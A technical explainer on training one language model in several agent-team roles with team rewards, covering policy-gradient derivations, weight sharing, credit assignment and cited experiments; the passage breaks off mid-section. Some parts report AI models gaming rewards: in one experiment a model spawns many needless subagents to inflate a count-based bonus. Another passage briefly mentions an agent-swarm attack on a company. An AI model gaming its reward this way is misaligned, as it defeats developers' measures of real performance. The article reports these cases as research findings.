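# Training One Model in Several Roles on a Team Reward: Team-Level Optimization and the Reach of Gradients

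## Agent teams trained apart, trained together, and trained as one model

A language-model agent team is a group of language-model instances that work on one task and pass text to one another. One instance may write a solution while another checks it for errors, or one may divide a research question into parts and assign them to the others. Developers build such teams partly for speed, since agents can work in parallel, and partly because one agent can catch mistakes that another missed.

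In most agent teams, each model was trained separately. A developer writes instructions for each role and connects the roles, but doesn't train the models any further. More recently, researchers have begun to train the models as a team by running the team on many tasks and adjusting the models according to how well it did. In some of these systems one model fills every role, so training updates a single set of weights using text from all the roles. Whether this counts as training a team or training one model depends on what the training step does.

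### Roles, episodes and the policy gradient

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) after a given text. The numbers inside the network that determine these probabilities are its *weights*. The network is also called a *policy* when it is treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to next tokens in each context. A developer turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model produces text, a surrounding program called the *harness* carries out any action specified in the text, such as running code or searching the web, and the outcome is added to the context for the next turn. In a team, the harness also delivers messages and determines when the work ends.

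A *role* is a position in the team, and a prompt alone can assign it. The harness prompts one instance to solve the problem and another to check the solution. Because a policy responds to context, the same weights can produce quite different text under the two prompts. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple team of this kind. A generator answers a mathematics problem, and an evaluator returns a verdict with a critique. Unless the verdict is "correct", the generator revises its answer, up to a limit of three generator turns in total.

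An *episode* is one complete run of the team on one task, from the prompt to the final answer. It ends with a *reward*, a number that scores the result, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Dr. MAS* (2026) represents an episode as a list of steps $(s_t, a_t, k_t)$, where $s_t$ is the context, $a_t$ the text produced and $k_t$ the agent that produced it. The whole list receives a single reward $R$, which has no agent label.

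Reinforcement learning uses the reward to change the weights. In the family of methods that concerns language models most, the *policy gradient*, the model attempts a task several times, and the update then makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely. In outline:

$$g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t}),\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}$$

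Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $G$ for the number of episodes on the task. The token $a_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th that the model wrote in episode $i$, and $c_{i,t}$ is the model's full context when it wrote that token. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make the token more likely in that context. The *advantage* $A_i$ determines whether to move the weights in that direction or the opposite one, and how strongly. Training takes a small step along $g$, then repeats with new episodes. Practical versions also limit how far a single step can move the policy, and they differ in how they average over tokens.

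This method of computing the advantage by comparing episodes on the same task comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024. If four episodes on one problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their average $\bar R$ and standard deviation $s_R$ are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes every token in the first and last episodes more likely in its context, including any false start from which the model later recovered, and every token in the middle two less likely, including any correct algebra. If all four had succeeded, their rewards would have equaled the average, and the problem would have contributed nothing to the update.

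This method is crude, but it works for single models because it repeats over a great many episodes. A useful step appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so the changes to its probability add up, while the changes for irrelevant tokens tend to cancel. The formula doesn't require all the tokens to come from the same role, so the same update can be applied to a team.

### Which weights, and whose result

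Training methods for agent teams can differ separately in which weights an update changes and in whose result determines the direction of the change. The two labels commonly used to sort agent teams are useful shorthand, but they don't separate these differences. In *joint training*, the members learn on episodes in which they work together. A *composed system* consists of models that never trained on the team's result.

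*UnityMAS-O* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for training agent teams, defines exact terms for how roles share models. It writes $\mathcal V$ for the set of roles, $\mathcal M$ for the set of trainable models, and $\phi:\mathcal V\to\mathcal M$ for the mapping that assigns a model to each role. Under *full sharing*, all roles use the same model. Under *full separation*, each role has its own. Under *partial sharing*, some roles share a model while others use different ones. The mapping also directs the training data, so each model trains only on the text and rewards from the roles it served. With full sharing, text from every role therefore updates one set of weights, although the software still tracks which role produced what.

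Informal labels for these arrangements can mislead. Chen and colleagues trained M-ASK, a search team whose five roles plan, search, summarize, update a store of findings and answer. They compared a run with all five roles on one 3-billion-parameter model against a run they call "independent". The "independent" run used four models, with planning and answering on the same one, so it counts as partial sharing by their own definition. Both runs began at an F1 score of about 0.20 (F1 measures the overlap between the given answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1). The fully shared run peaked at 0.522, and the four-model run climbed slightly faster and peaked at 0.529. With only one run of each, a gap of 0.007 is no basis for preferring either arrangement.

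A model can also fill a role without having its weights updated. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2.5 train only the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work, and freeze the subagents that carry it out. The stated reasons were instability and the difficulty of telling which agent had earned the reward. A frozen subagent still affects the episode, and so the reward the orchestrator learns from.

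The second matter, whose result counts, is easiest to see when the division of weights is held constant. Zeng and colleagues also trained a voting team, in which three generators answer independently and an aggregator chooses among their answers or combines them. In the main experiments, every role received the reward for the team's final answer, so a generator that was wrong could still receive a full reward if the aggregator settled on the right answer. In a control experiment, the researchers instead scored each generator on its own answer, keeping the prompts, the workflow and the division of weights the same.

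A formula for the team's objective does not necessarily settle this point. Chen and colleagues define theirs as the expected return of the entire execution, but that return may include rewards for particular roles and turns as well as for the episode as a whole. One can tell what a role is learning to do only by looking at the reward it receives.

Crossing the two questions gives the following table, with one real system in each cell.

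| Weights that the update changes | Paid for the team's result | Paid for the role's own part |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | Avalon-M1: a chief executive and up to eight specialists on one model (Zarov and colleagues) | M-ASK search team, five roles on one model (Chen and colleagues) |
| Partial sharing | Voting team: three voters share one small adapter, the aggregator has another (Zeng and colleagues) | M-ASK search team, five roles on four models (Chen and colleagues) |
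| Full separation | Parallel retrieval: one model splits the question, another answers it (Chen and colleagues) | Code team: planner, coder and reflector on three models (Chen and colleagues) |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen base model, so agents with different adapters still share most of their weights. The voting team belongs under partial sharing only if its three voters count as three positions. If "voter" is one role, each role has its own adapter and the team moves down a row. Some teams also don't fit neatly into one column. In the parallel-retrieval team, both models receive the score of the final answer, but each is also penalized for its own badly formatted output. In the code team, the planner and coder receive the same reward in each round, which is the test score after the first round and the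 improvement in that score after each later round. "Own part" therefore means a round's part here, rather than a single agent's.

A shared policy trained on the team's result sits in the top left cell, and it can be classified in two ways. Judged by its weights, it looks like ordinary single-agent training, because there is one network and one update, and all differences between the roles come from context. Judged by its reward, it looks like joint training, because the score depends on what all the roles did together, and a token written in one role becomes more or less probable depending on how another role later used it. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because roles can share weights without all receiving the same reward, as in the next cell to the right. In M-ASK, for example, the planning role earns the score of its initial answer and the answering role earns the score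 of each answer it gives after that, while the search, summary and update roles share a reward for how much their turn improved the answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes another system in which one model serves as both planner and worker and receives role-specific rewards.

Composed systems do not appear in the table because none of their training updates depended on the team, but they can still have identical weights in every role. Zeng and colleagues built such a system by training a model alone on mathematics and code, then placing it in every position of a team. Inspecting the weights would not distinguish this arrangement from full sharing, since the two differ only in how the weights were trained. The composed system matched or beat the jointly trained voting teams and the teams in which an orchestrator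 plans for three workers. In the largest voting experiment on mathematics, with a model of 4 billion parameters, the team trained as a shared policy reached 59.4 percent, 11.6 points below the solo-trained model in the same structure. Only the generator-and-evaluator team, with a separate adapter for each role, did better than its solo-trained counterpart.

Each configuration in that study ran only once, so the individual margins deserve some caution. On the other side, Zarov and colleagues placed Nemotron 3 Super, a model that shares its base with theirs but did not go through their team training, in the same organisation harness, and its scores fell on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The two models also differ in the rest of their post-training, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast is due to team training. These results suggest that whether training agents together yields a better team has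 to be measured case by case.

### From collectives to shared policies

The underlying distinction is older than these systems. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished three ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, might come to consist of many parts. A single AGI might have several modules that developers train end to end, meaning together on one objective. Interlinked systems might each provide a service and complete tasks together, a model known as Comprehensive AI Services. Or many individual AIs might work together roughly as groups of people do, forming a *collective AGI*.

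The essay deals with the last of these, collective AGI, which Ngo defined largely by how it is trained. Optimisation acts on the policies of individual members, and they cooperate because their incentives favour it. The members are similar and may even start out identical. Each is generally intelligent by itself, so it can take on various roles.

A shared policy trained on a team reward combines features of two of Ngo's categories. Its members are copies of one broadly capable model and can fill any position, as in a collective, but a central process trains them on a single objective, as it would the modules of a single AGI. Ngo's categories are based on the assumption that the properties of each type would occur together, which does not hold for systems such as Avalon-M1.

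This affects what Ngo called "fine-tunability", the ease of retraining a system toward new goals. He argued that developers can train a single AGI on a new objective just as they trained it on the old one. For a collective whose members learned individually, they may lack good methods of assigning credit when the whole group works on one task. In an example he took from Sunehag and colleagues (2017), an agent that begins to learn a new skill may get in the way of the others and lower the team's reward, so it learns to abandon the skill. Ngo expected this problem to be especially relevant where developers had produced the collective by copying an agent that trained alone, because methods for training agents together might by then have fallen behind.

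A shared policy removes part of this difficulty because developers have only one set of weights to retrain and one objective to retrain them on. Assigning credit is still a problem, because developers cannot tell from a team score which copy earned it.

In a comment on the essay, Donald Hobson doubted that there is a real division between one AI and many, and proposed a scale of relatedness that runs from bitwise identical systems to systems with different architectures. One step on the scale, "No common memory, same net", nearly describes two roles of a shared policy at the start of an episode, before they have exchanged any messages. In the longest discussion, Wei Dai asked Ngo what he meant by calling one system "safer" than another, and the two then disagreed over how thoroughly someone should work out an argument for AI risk before others give it much weight. They did not discuss retraining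 a collective.

Ngo's other posts from this period identify a more general obstacle. In *Multi-agent safety*, he predicted that the reward would not directly encourage the most interesting behaviour of agents trained among other agents. Agents rewarded for gathering virtual food, for example, might invent ways of communicating or form coalitions to gather more. His *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021) also claims that standard safety techniques will not work in multi-agent training, since most of them depend on constructing a safe reward. Ngo presented the eight claims as worth investigating but said he did not believe all of them as stated.

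Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as people intend, want to know whether success in shaping a single model by gradients would carry over to a team. In a reply beneath *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo pointed out that someone could trust one AI system without trusting a thousand copies of it working together. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly concludes that the safety properties of individual agents often don't make the group safe. Its cases include the attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on another company.

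## How one update reaches every role

A team's score depends on text from all of its roles, and a shared policy writes all of that text. The gradient of the team's expected score therefore includes a contribution from every role, and a single policy-gradient update can estimate these contributions together. A few lines of algebra show why, and what a training setup must get right for its update to point toward a better team result.

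### The gradient of the team's reward

Let $\tau$ stand for the full transcript of an episode, including the task and all tool responses. Because the model samples its tokens, the same weights $\theta$ can produce many different episodes, each with some probability $P_\theta(\tau)$. The team's expected reward is the average of $R(\tau)$ over them:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

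The weights enter this sum only through $P_\theta(\tau)$. As long as the scorer lies outside the model in training, a finished transcript keeps its score whatever happens to the weights, so training can change only how often such transcripts occur. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, which gives

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

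The slope is now an average over episodes, which training can estimate by running the team many times.

An episode grows piece by piece, so its probability is a product:

$$P_\theta(\tau)=P(q)\;\prod_{k}\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_{k,t}\mid c_{k,t})\;\prod_{e}P_{\text{tool}}(s_e\mid h_e)$$

Here $q$ is the task, and $a_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th token that copy $k$ of the model wrote. Its context $c_{k,t}$ holds the role prompt, the copy's own earlier text and anything the harness has added. Each $s_e$ is a tool response, and $h_e$ is the call that produced it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The factors for the task and the tools don't contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero, and only the model's own tokens remain:

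$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{k,t}\mid c_{k,t})\Big]$$

In the gradient, one reward multiplies a sum over all tokens from all roles, each conditioned on the context in which the model wrote it. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) derived this gradient in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* for their method, MATPO, in which a planner and its workers run on one model. (Their printed objective appears to have two errors, a "min" where the method maximizes and an inverted probability ratio.) *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) factors the episode in the same way, with one factor for the planner's transcript and one for each worker's, conditioned on the planner action that called that worker.

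A tool response has no term of its own in the update, but it still affects the update. It is in the context of every later token, so it influences the direction in which those tokens move the weights, and it may determine whether the team succeeds. The update can teach the model to write better queries, but it doesn't train the search engine to return better pages.

A message between copies appears in two transcripts but should count only once. When a worker sends a report to the planner, the model generates the words in the worker's context, so they contribute a term there. The harness then pastes them into the planner's context. Given what the worker wrote, the pasted text has probability 1, so its log-probability is 0. Counting it again would train the planner role to produce worker reports from the planner's prompt. Mo and colleagues avoid this by masking prompts, questions and tool responses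 out of the loss, so each transcript contributes only the text its own role generated.

The formula also doesn't require a derivative to pass through the message. Suppose the planner sometimes asks a worker for "the film's release year" and sometimes for "details of the film". If the precise request tends to appear in successful episodes, its tokens become more probable without anyone computing how the worker's reply depends on the request.

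Another way to see the result is to imagine that every role had separate weights, with a team reward $\tilde J(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$. A shared policy sets all of them equal, so $J(\theta)=\tilde J(\theta,\dots,\theta)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial\tilde J}{\partial\theta_k}\Big|_{\theta_1=\dots=\theta_n=\theta}$$

Each term is the slope of the team reward for one role, with the other roles held fixed. Training a shared policy on the team reward adds these slopes together.

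In practice, trainers multiply by an advantage instead of the raw reward. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient if the baseline is independent of the episode it applies to, because token probabilities sum to 1 and the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is therefore zero. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proves that this also holds for subagents' tokens when the baseline is the average team reward of the other episodes on the same task. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how much each task counts. With a large group of episodes, rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a task the team solves half the time and 0.3 on one it solves a tenth of the time. Each task's part of the update still points toward higher expected reward on that task, but the harder task gets more weight than it has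 in $J$.

### A team of two copies

A small example shows how much each role contributes. Two copies of one model each make a choice without seeing the other's, and each chooses correctly with probability $p$. The team scores 1 if both are correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose training can adjust $p$ directly.

The expected reward is $J=p^2$, and its slope is $2p$, or 0.8 at $p=0.4$. The gradient formula gives the same answer. Only episodes with two correct choices earn a reward, and these occur with probability $p^2$. In such an episode, each copy's choice contributes $\frac{d}{dp}\log p=1/p$, so the expectation is $p^2(1/p+1/p)=2p$. Each copy contributes half of this, which is 0.4 at $p=0.4$.

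If one copy is frozen at 0.4 and only the other is trained, the expected reward is $0.4p$, so the team can never succeed more than 40 percent of the time. The slope is 0.4, because the trained copy's term is unchanged but the partner's is gone. It stays at 0.4 as the trained copy improves, whereas it grows toward 2 when both copies are trained.

Finally, if we train both copies but reward each for its own choice, a copy's expected reward is $p$ and the slope of that reward in $p$ is 1, whatever the partner does.

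| What the update follows | Slope at $p=0.4$ | Best team success rate it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, both copies trained | 0.8 | 100% |
| Team reward, partner frozen at 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Each copy's own reward, both trained | 1 for each copy | 100% |

In this game, training on each copy's own reward leads to the same policy as training on the team reward, but with a steeper slope. The difference is larger when success is rare. At $p=0.01$, the team succeeds once in 10,000 episodes and the team reward has a slope of 0.02, while each copy's own reward still has a slope of 1. But individual rewards work here only because a correct choice by one copy can never hurt the team. If a copy could earn its own reward by, say, using up time that its partner needed, the two slopes could have opposite signs.

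The example also shows why training takes small steps. Each role's term is calculated as if the other roles stayed the same, but one step on shared weights changes all of them. Based on the slope, raising $p$ from 0.40 to 0.44 should add 0.032 to the team reward, and it actually adds 0.0336. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.60 should add 0.16 and actually adds 0.20. Here the actual gain is larger than the estimate, but when two roles interfere with each other, a large step can lower the team reward.

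### When a training step follows the gradient

A training step estimates $\nabla J$ for the full team only if every role receives the team reward, every role's tokens are in the loss, and the episodes come from the current team.

MATPO's design comes close to this. For each question, the harness produces a group of planner transcripts, each with the transcripts of the workers that the planner called. Mo and colleagues score the planner's final answer, compute its advantage within the group and copy that advantage to all the planner's workers. All the transcripts then form one batch, which updates one model. The reward is 90 percent accuracy and 10 percent correct formatting of tool calls, with half of the formatting score coming from the planner and half from the average over its workers. It is still a team reward because the planner and its workers all receive the same combined score, and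 a worker's malformed call can slightly lower the planner's reward.

Mo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model in several roles on questions that need several steps of search. They reported 42.60 percent accuracy on GAIA-text, a set of 103 questions for general assistants, compared with 32.16 percent for a model trained as a single agent. On two other research benchmarks, the multi-role model scored 33.00 percent compared with 30.14, and 63.64 percent compared with 56.22. The two systems differed in their harness as well as their training, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from the update.

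*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of whether one update reached several roles. A lead agent divides a broad research request, such as filling in a table about many entities, among up to ten subagents at a time. All the agents run on one 4-billion-parameter model, and every token in an episode receives the same advantage. On WideSearch, a benchmark of such requests, training raised the team's score for the accuracy of individual table entries (item F1) from 31.2 to 40.0 percent. A model trained as a single agent on the same data scored 28.1 percent.

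The researchers then mixed the trained and untrained models at evaluation, giving the trained weights only to the lead agent or only to the subagents. Either substitution improved item F1 over the untrained team by a similar amount, and using the trained weights in both roles did best. The update had therefore changed behaviour in both roles. Xu and colleagues also concluded that joint training is necessary for the best performance, but the experiment can't establish that because they never trained one role with the other frozen. Two roles improved separately might also have worked well together.

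#### Roles outside the loss

The frozen subagents of Kimi K2.5 contribute no tokens to the loss. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the subagents run on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training.

Mathematically, freezing a subagent makes it part of the environment. Like a page from a search engine, its words affect the reward but contribute no term to the gradient. The update is still a true gradient of the team's reward with respect to the behaviour of the orchestrator, the role in training, like the 0.4 in the two-copy game. It can teach the orchestrator to give clearer instructions or to avoid tasks that the old subagents do poorly, but it can't improve the subagents themselves.

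This arrangement addresses the developers' two concerns, unstable training and unclear credit. If the subagents don't change, the orchestrator has a stable target as it learns which subtasks suit them, and the update has to assign credit only to the orchestrator. However, training then optimizes the pairing of a new orchestrator with old subagents. If a developer later put the new weights into the subagents too, the resulting team would not have appeared in any training episode.

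#### A role's own reward

Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO) does the reverse, training every copy but paying each mainly for its own task. An agent in this system can call a function that starts another copy of itself on a subtask, and that copy can do the same, so an episode forms a tree. Copy $k$ earns

$$r_k=s_k+\lambda\,\bar s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the copy did its own task. The second term is a bonus for delegating well, where $\bar s_k$ is the average score of the copies it called directly (0 if it called none) and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Gandhi and colleagues used $\lambda=0$ in two of their three main experiments and 0.4 in the other. When they had no exact check for a subtask, they used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge it.

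They write the objective as expected reward averaged over the levels of the tree, but the update isn't quite the gradient of that objective. A parent decides which subtasks exist, so the full gradient would also weight the parent's tokens by its descendants' rewards. The practical update weights each copy's tokens by that copy's reward alone. With $\lambda=0$, a parent gets no reward for setting a subtask its child could solve, except through the effect on its own result, and a child gets no reward for helping the whole team succeed.

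Departing from the team's gradient in this way helped. Gandhi and colleagues trained four variants for 100 steps on TextCraft-Synth, a synthetic crafting game in which making one item may require making several others first. Two variants gave every copy the reward of the root agent, which received the original task. The other two scored each copy on its own task. Within each pair, one variant gave every level of the tree equal weight and the other pooled all transcripts.

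| Reward for subagents | Levels weighted equally | All transcripts pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Own task | 89% | 75% |
| Root agent's result | 79% | 61% |

The variant closest to the derived formula, which applied the root's reward to everything without reweighting, came last. This is consistent with the algebra, which describes the average update direction over infinitely many episodes. A real batch is small, and a shared reward is a very noisy measure of what any one subagent did. The game also resembles the two-copy example, since successfully crafting an ingredient rarely harms the larger task. Dividing credit while keeping the team's result as the goal is a separate problem.

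In another experiment, the researchers changed the bonus to count the successful subagents instead of averaging their success. The model learned to launch many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training steps took longer and longer, and after step 40 the success rate fell sharply. The updates were still raising the reward, but the reward no longer tracked the team's result.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), which builds on RAO, treats decomposing, solving and evaluating subtasks as three abilities of one shared policy. It reports evidence that each ability needs its own training signal. Some roles may therefore improve slowly even when each update reaches all of them.

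#### Episodes from an earlier team

The formula averages over episodes that the current weights would produce. Sampling new episodes is slow, which is a reason to reuse old ones after the weights have changed. Reuse changes more in a team than it does for a single model, because each role's partners in the old episodes also acted with the old weights.

Two copies must save their work in the same one of two folders, A or B, without consulting each other. Each picks A with probability $q$, so the team's success rate is $q^2+(1-q)^2$, whose slope with respect to $q$ is $4q-2$. Suppose an update uses episodes collected when $q$ was 0.45, and other updates have since raised $q$ to 0.55. Choosing B succeeded more often in those episodes, so the slope computed from them is −0.2 and the update lowers $q$. But the true slope is now +0.2, because choosing A succeeds more often with the current team.

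Most training methods correct for old data by multiplying each token's term by a ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. That ratio adjusts for how often a copy would now choose A, but not for how often its partner would, so in the folder game the corrected slope is still −0.2.

*TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this error builds up when the agents have separate weights and are updated in turn. If a trainer collects one set of episodes and uses it to update every agent in sequence, the last agent learns from episodes played with outdated versions of all its partners. The remedy is to run the team again after each agent's update and to limit how far each update may move an agent.

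The theory gives a guaranteed minimum improvement, consisting of the estimated gains minus a penalty. If each update can move its agent by at most $\delta$ (measured as a divergence between the old and new token probabilities), fresh episodes bring a penalty proportional to $n\sqrt\delta$ for $n$ agents. With old episodes, the $i$-th agent pays for its own change and for all $i-1$ changes before it, so the total is proportional to

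$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,\sqrt\delta=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}\sqrt\delta$$

For three agents the penalty doubles from 3 units to 6, and for ten it grows from 10 units to 55. These are theoretical bounds, and the actual harm may be much smaller. In experiments on mathematics and logic with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues report an average advantage of 7.1 percent over single-agent training and ordinary turn-by-turn training. This approach requires a new round of sampling for every agent.

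A shared policy has no such queue, because one step updates all the roles from the same episodes. Old episodes can still enter because trainers often take several steps on one batch, and some generate new episodes while the previous update is still running. Gandhi and colleagues generated episodes during updates and accepted those up to three batches old. Xu and colleagues found training more stable when it waited for all the episodes to finish, but generating episodes then took up nearly 90 percent of each training step. The folder game exaggerates the danger of old episodes for typical systems, since three small updates seldom reverse what a good partner would do.

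#### Clipping and averaging

When all of these conditions are met, the update still differs somewhat from $\nabla J$. GRPO and related methods clip the update, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction. On the first step after sampling, the old and new probabilities are equal, so clipping has no effect. On later steps on the same samples, clipping removes the contributions of some tokens, which changes both the direction and the size of the update.

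Averaging over length affects the update from the start. The derived gradient is a plain sum over tokens, but MATPO divides each episode's terms by the total number of tokens its planner and workers wrote, which is equivalent to dividing the advantage by the length. If two successful episodes have the same advantage but one is 2,000 tokens long and the other 8,000, each token in the shorter one gets four times the weight. Among failed episodes, the longer one is corrected less per token.

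WideSeek-R1 instead averages over each agent's tokens and then over the agents in the episode. Xu and colleagues introduced the average over agents because, without it, episodes with many subagents could dominate the update, and the lead agent tended to start more subagents without improving the answer. Adjustments like this can make training more stable, and they also determine how much each role contributes to the gradient. But once the weight on a token depends on what happened in the episode, the derivation no longer guarantees that the expected step raises the team's reward, so this has to be checked by running the trained team.

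### Climbing from one team or searching all teams

The phrase "team-level optimization" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, an update optimizes the team if its expected direction raises the team's expected reward, given the team's harness and its way of sharing weights. In the strong sense, training finds the best of all the teams the developer could have built, including teams with other harnesses and teams whose members have different weights.

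The derivation supports the weak sense. A gradient is the slope at the current weights, so following it leads to better teams nearby but is not guaranteed to reach the best one, even among teams of identical copies. Progress is not always smooth either. When Gandhi and colleagues trained agents to answer questions about very long transcripts, the root agent spent roughly steps 40 to 80 printing the whole document and running out of room in its own context, then returned to splitting the document among subagents.

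Training a shared policy cannot find teams whose members have different weights. The policy's gradient is the sum of the gradients from each role, so training can stop where they cancel. If the planner's role would gain from raising a certain weight and the worker's role would gain equally from lowering it, the sum is zero and the weight does not change, even though a team with separate weights could improve in both roles. Training with separate weights searches a wider set of teams. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write their objective this way in *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation*, as a maximum over a collection $\Theta$ that has its own parameters for each role, though the objective still covers only one workflow at a time.

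Other methods, such as AFlow and GPTSwarm, keep the weights fixed and search over workflows for better prompts and better ways of connecting the agents. Wang and colleagues compared both with a team of a solver and a verifier. The agents in all these teams ran on a 4-billion-parameter model, although AFlow used a 235-billion-parameter model to search for workflows. Averaged over their six mathematics benchmarks, the untrained solver and verifier answered 43.2 percent of problems correctly, compared with 44.4 percent for AFlow and 42.2 percent for GPTSwarm. Training the solver and verifier with GRPO on the outcome, without changing how they interacted, raised their average to 55.5 percent. Weight training did much better than workflow search here, but the comparison covers only agents built on one small model, in one subject. It also did not include a workflow search that trained the weights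 of every candidate team.

The harness can matter a good deal, and it is usually people who adjust it. Mo and colleagues found that MATPO improved when each worker ended with a summary for the planner. Without the summary, the planner received the worker's raw last block of text, which might be an unfinished tool call. Repeating the user's original question in the worker's prompt also helped. The researchers tried both changes by hand. Gradient updates would not have produced either one, because they change the model's weights, not the harness.

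The gradient can nevertheless change part of a team's structure if the harness lets the model choose that part by writing text. In RAO, the model decides whether to delegate, how many copies to start and what to ask of them. After training on medium-difficulty crafting tasks with at most six levels of delegation, it went deeper than six on harder tasks when the limit allowed. On the long transcripts, it nearly always used a single layer of subagents. WideSeek-R1's training could not have produced a team with more than one layer, because Xu and colleagues had barred subagents from starting their own subagents after finding that nested delegation destabilized training. TeamTR likewise treats the router, which decides who acts next, as a fixed part of the environment. Its guarantee covers the updates that follow when a developer replaces one agent with another, but not the replacement itself.

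Mo and colleagues describe a failure on this boundary. Their planner sometimes noticed that a worker's report was wrong and objected, but then gave in and followed the mistaken lead. They suspect this happened because the harness delivered the reports as user messages, which the model tended to go along with. More training on the team's reward could weaken that tendency by making the planner persist in its objections. Delivering the reports in a different format might remove the problem at once, but a developer would have to make that change.

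## Rewards for the team, for one role, and against another role

An update can reach every role without optimizing the team. Sharing weights settles which parameters change, but the trainer still chooses which reward multiplies the tokens of each role. If $R_k$ is the reward for role $k$ and $A_k$ the advantage computed from it, the expected update to a shared policy is

$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k A_k\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{k,t}\mid c_{k,t})\Big]$$

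When every role receives the team reward, the sum of the roles' gradients is the gradient derived earlier. A trainer can also score each role on its own job, or reward one role for another's failure, but following the summed gradient may then not improve the team.

### Every role receives the team's score

Under a common reward, every role receives $R_k=R(\tau)$. Parallel solvers are a good test of this rule's effect because they all do the same job and a trainer could reasonably reward either each solver's answer or the result of the whole set.

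Suppose $k$ copies of a model attempt a problem independently, and each succeeds with probability $p$. As in the two-copy game, rewarding each copy for its own answer gives a slope of 1. If every copy instead earns a reward when at least one of them is right, the expected reward is the quantity known as pass@k:

$$J=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \frac{dJ}{dp}=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Each copy contributes $(1-p)^{k-1}$ to this slope, the probability that all the other copies fail. With ten copies, this probability is 0.39 if each copy solves the problem 10% of the time and 0.002 if each solves it 50% of the time. The set reward therefore concentrates training on problems that the whole set still often fails.

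The two rules can also pull in different directions. Suppose approach A works on 60 percent of problems and approach B on the other 40 percent, and a solver can't tell in advance which kind it faces. Two copies each choose A with probability $q$. Rewarding each copy for its own answer pushes $q$ to 1, so both copies always use A and the pair solves 60 percent of problems. Rewarding both copies for the pair's result gives

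$$J(q)=1-0.6(1-q)^2-0.4q^2$$

which is highest at $q=0.6$, where the pair solves 76 percent. Each copy is now less accurate on its own (52 percent), but the copies fail together less often. Two models with separate weights could take one approach each and solve everything, and so could a shared policy if the prompts told the copies which was which.

With pass@k, a trainer can compare the set's score with and without each attempt and give more credit to an attempt that succeeded where the others failed. Assigning credit to individual attempts is harder when a later step combines them, because two partial solutions may be useful only together. *SPIRAL* (2026) therefore gives the whole set of parallel reasoning traces one learning signal, so that the model learns both to write traces that work well together and to combine them.

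Most teams alternate between parallel work and single decisions. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, take as their unit the *active set*, meaning the outputs that the system uses together to reach its next state. If a router sends out five search queries at once, the five form one active set, while a verifier's verdict forms a set by itself. All members of a set receive the same advantage, computed from the team's later return. The method also limits how far an update can change the set's combined probability, using the ratio

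$$\rho=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_j\Big)$$

where $K$ is the size of the set and $\ell_j$ is the change in the log-probability of output $j$ since sampling. If the changes are uncorrelated and equally variable, a plain sum varies more as the set grows and an average varies less, while dividing by $\sqrt K$ keeps the spread constant. With five parallel queries and a 3-billion-parameter model, this scaling gave 40.1 percent average accuracy on search questions, compared with 38.6 for the sum and 34.7 for the average. It also means that each output in a set of five has only 0.45 times the weight of an output that acts alone, so the update departs slightly from the team's exact gradient.

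Yang and colleagues report gains on search of 3.2 and 1.8 points, for two model sizes, over the best earlier method they list. On mathematics the gain is only 0.2 points, less than the variation between their own runs. They took the competing figures from other papers instead of rerunning those methods, so the comparison provides little evidence about the reward rule. Their method can be used whether or not the agents share weights.

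#### Bonuses for working as a team

A common reward can include more than the team's result. DeepSeek trained the team mode of a recent model with a reward that, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has three parts. In outline,

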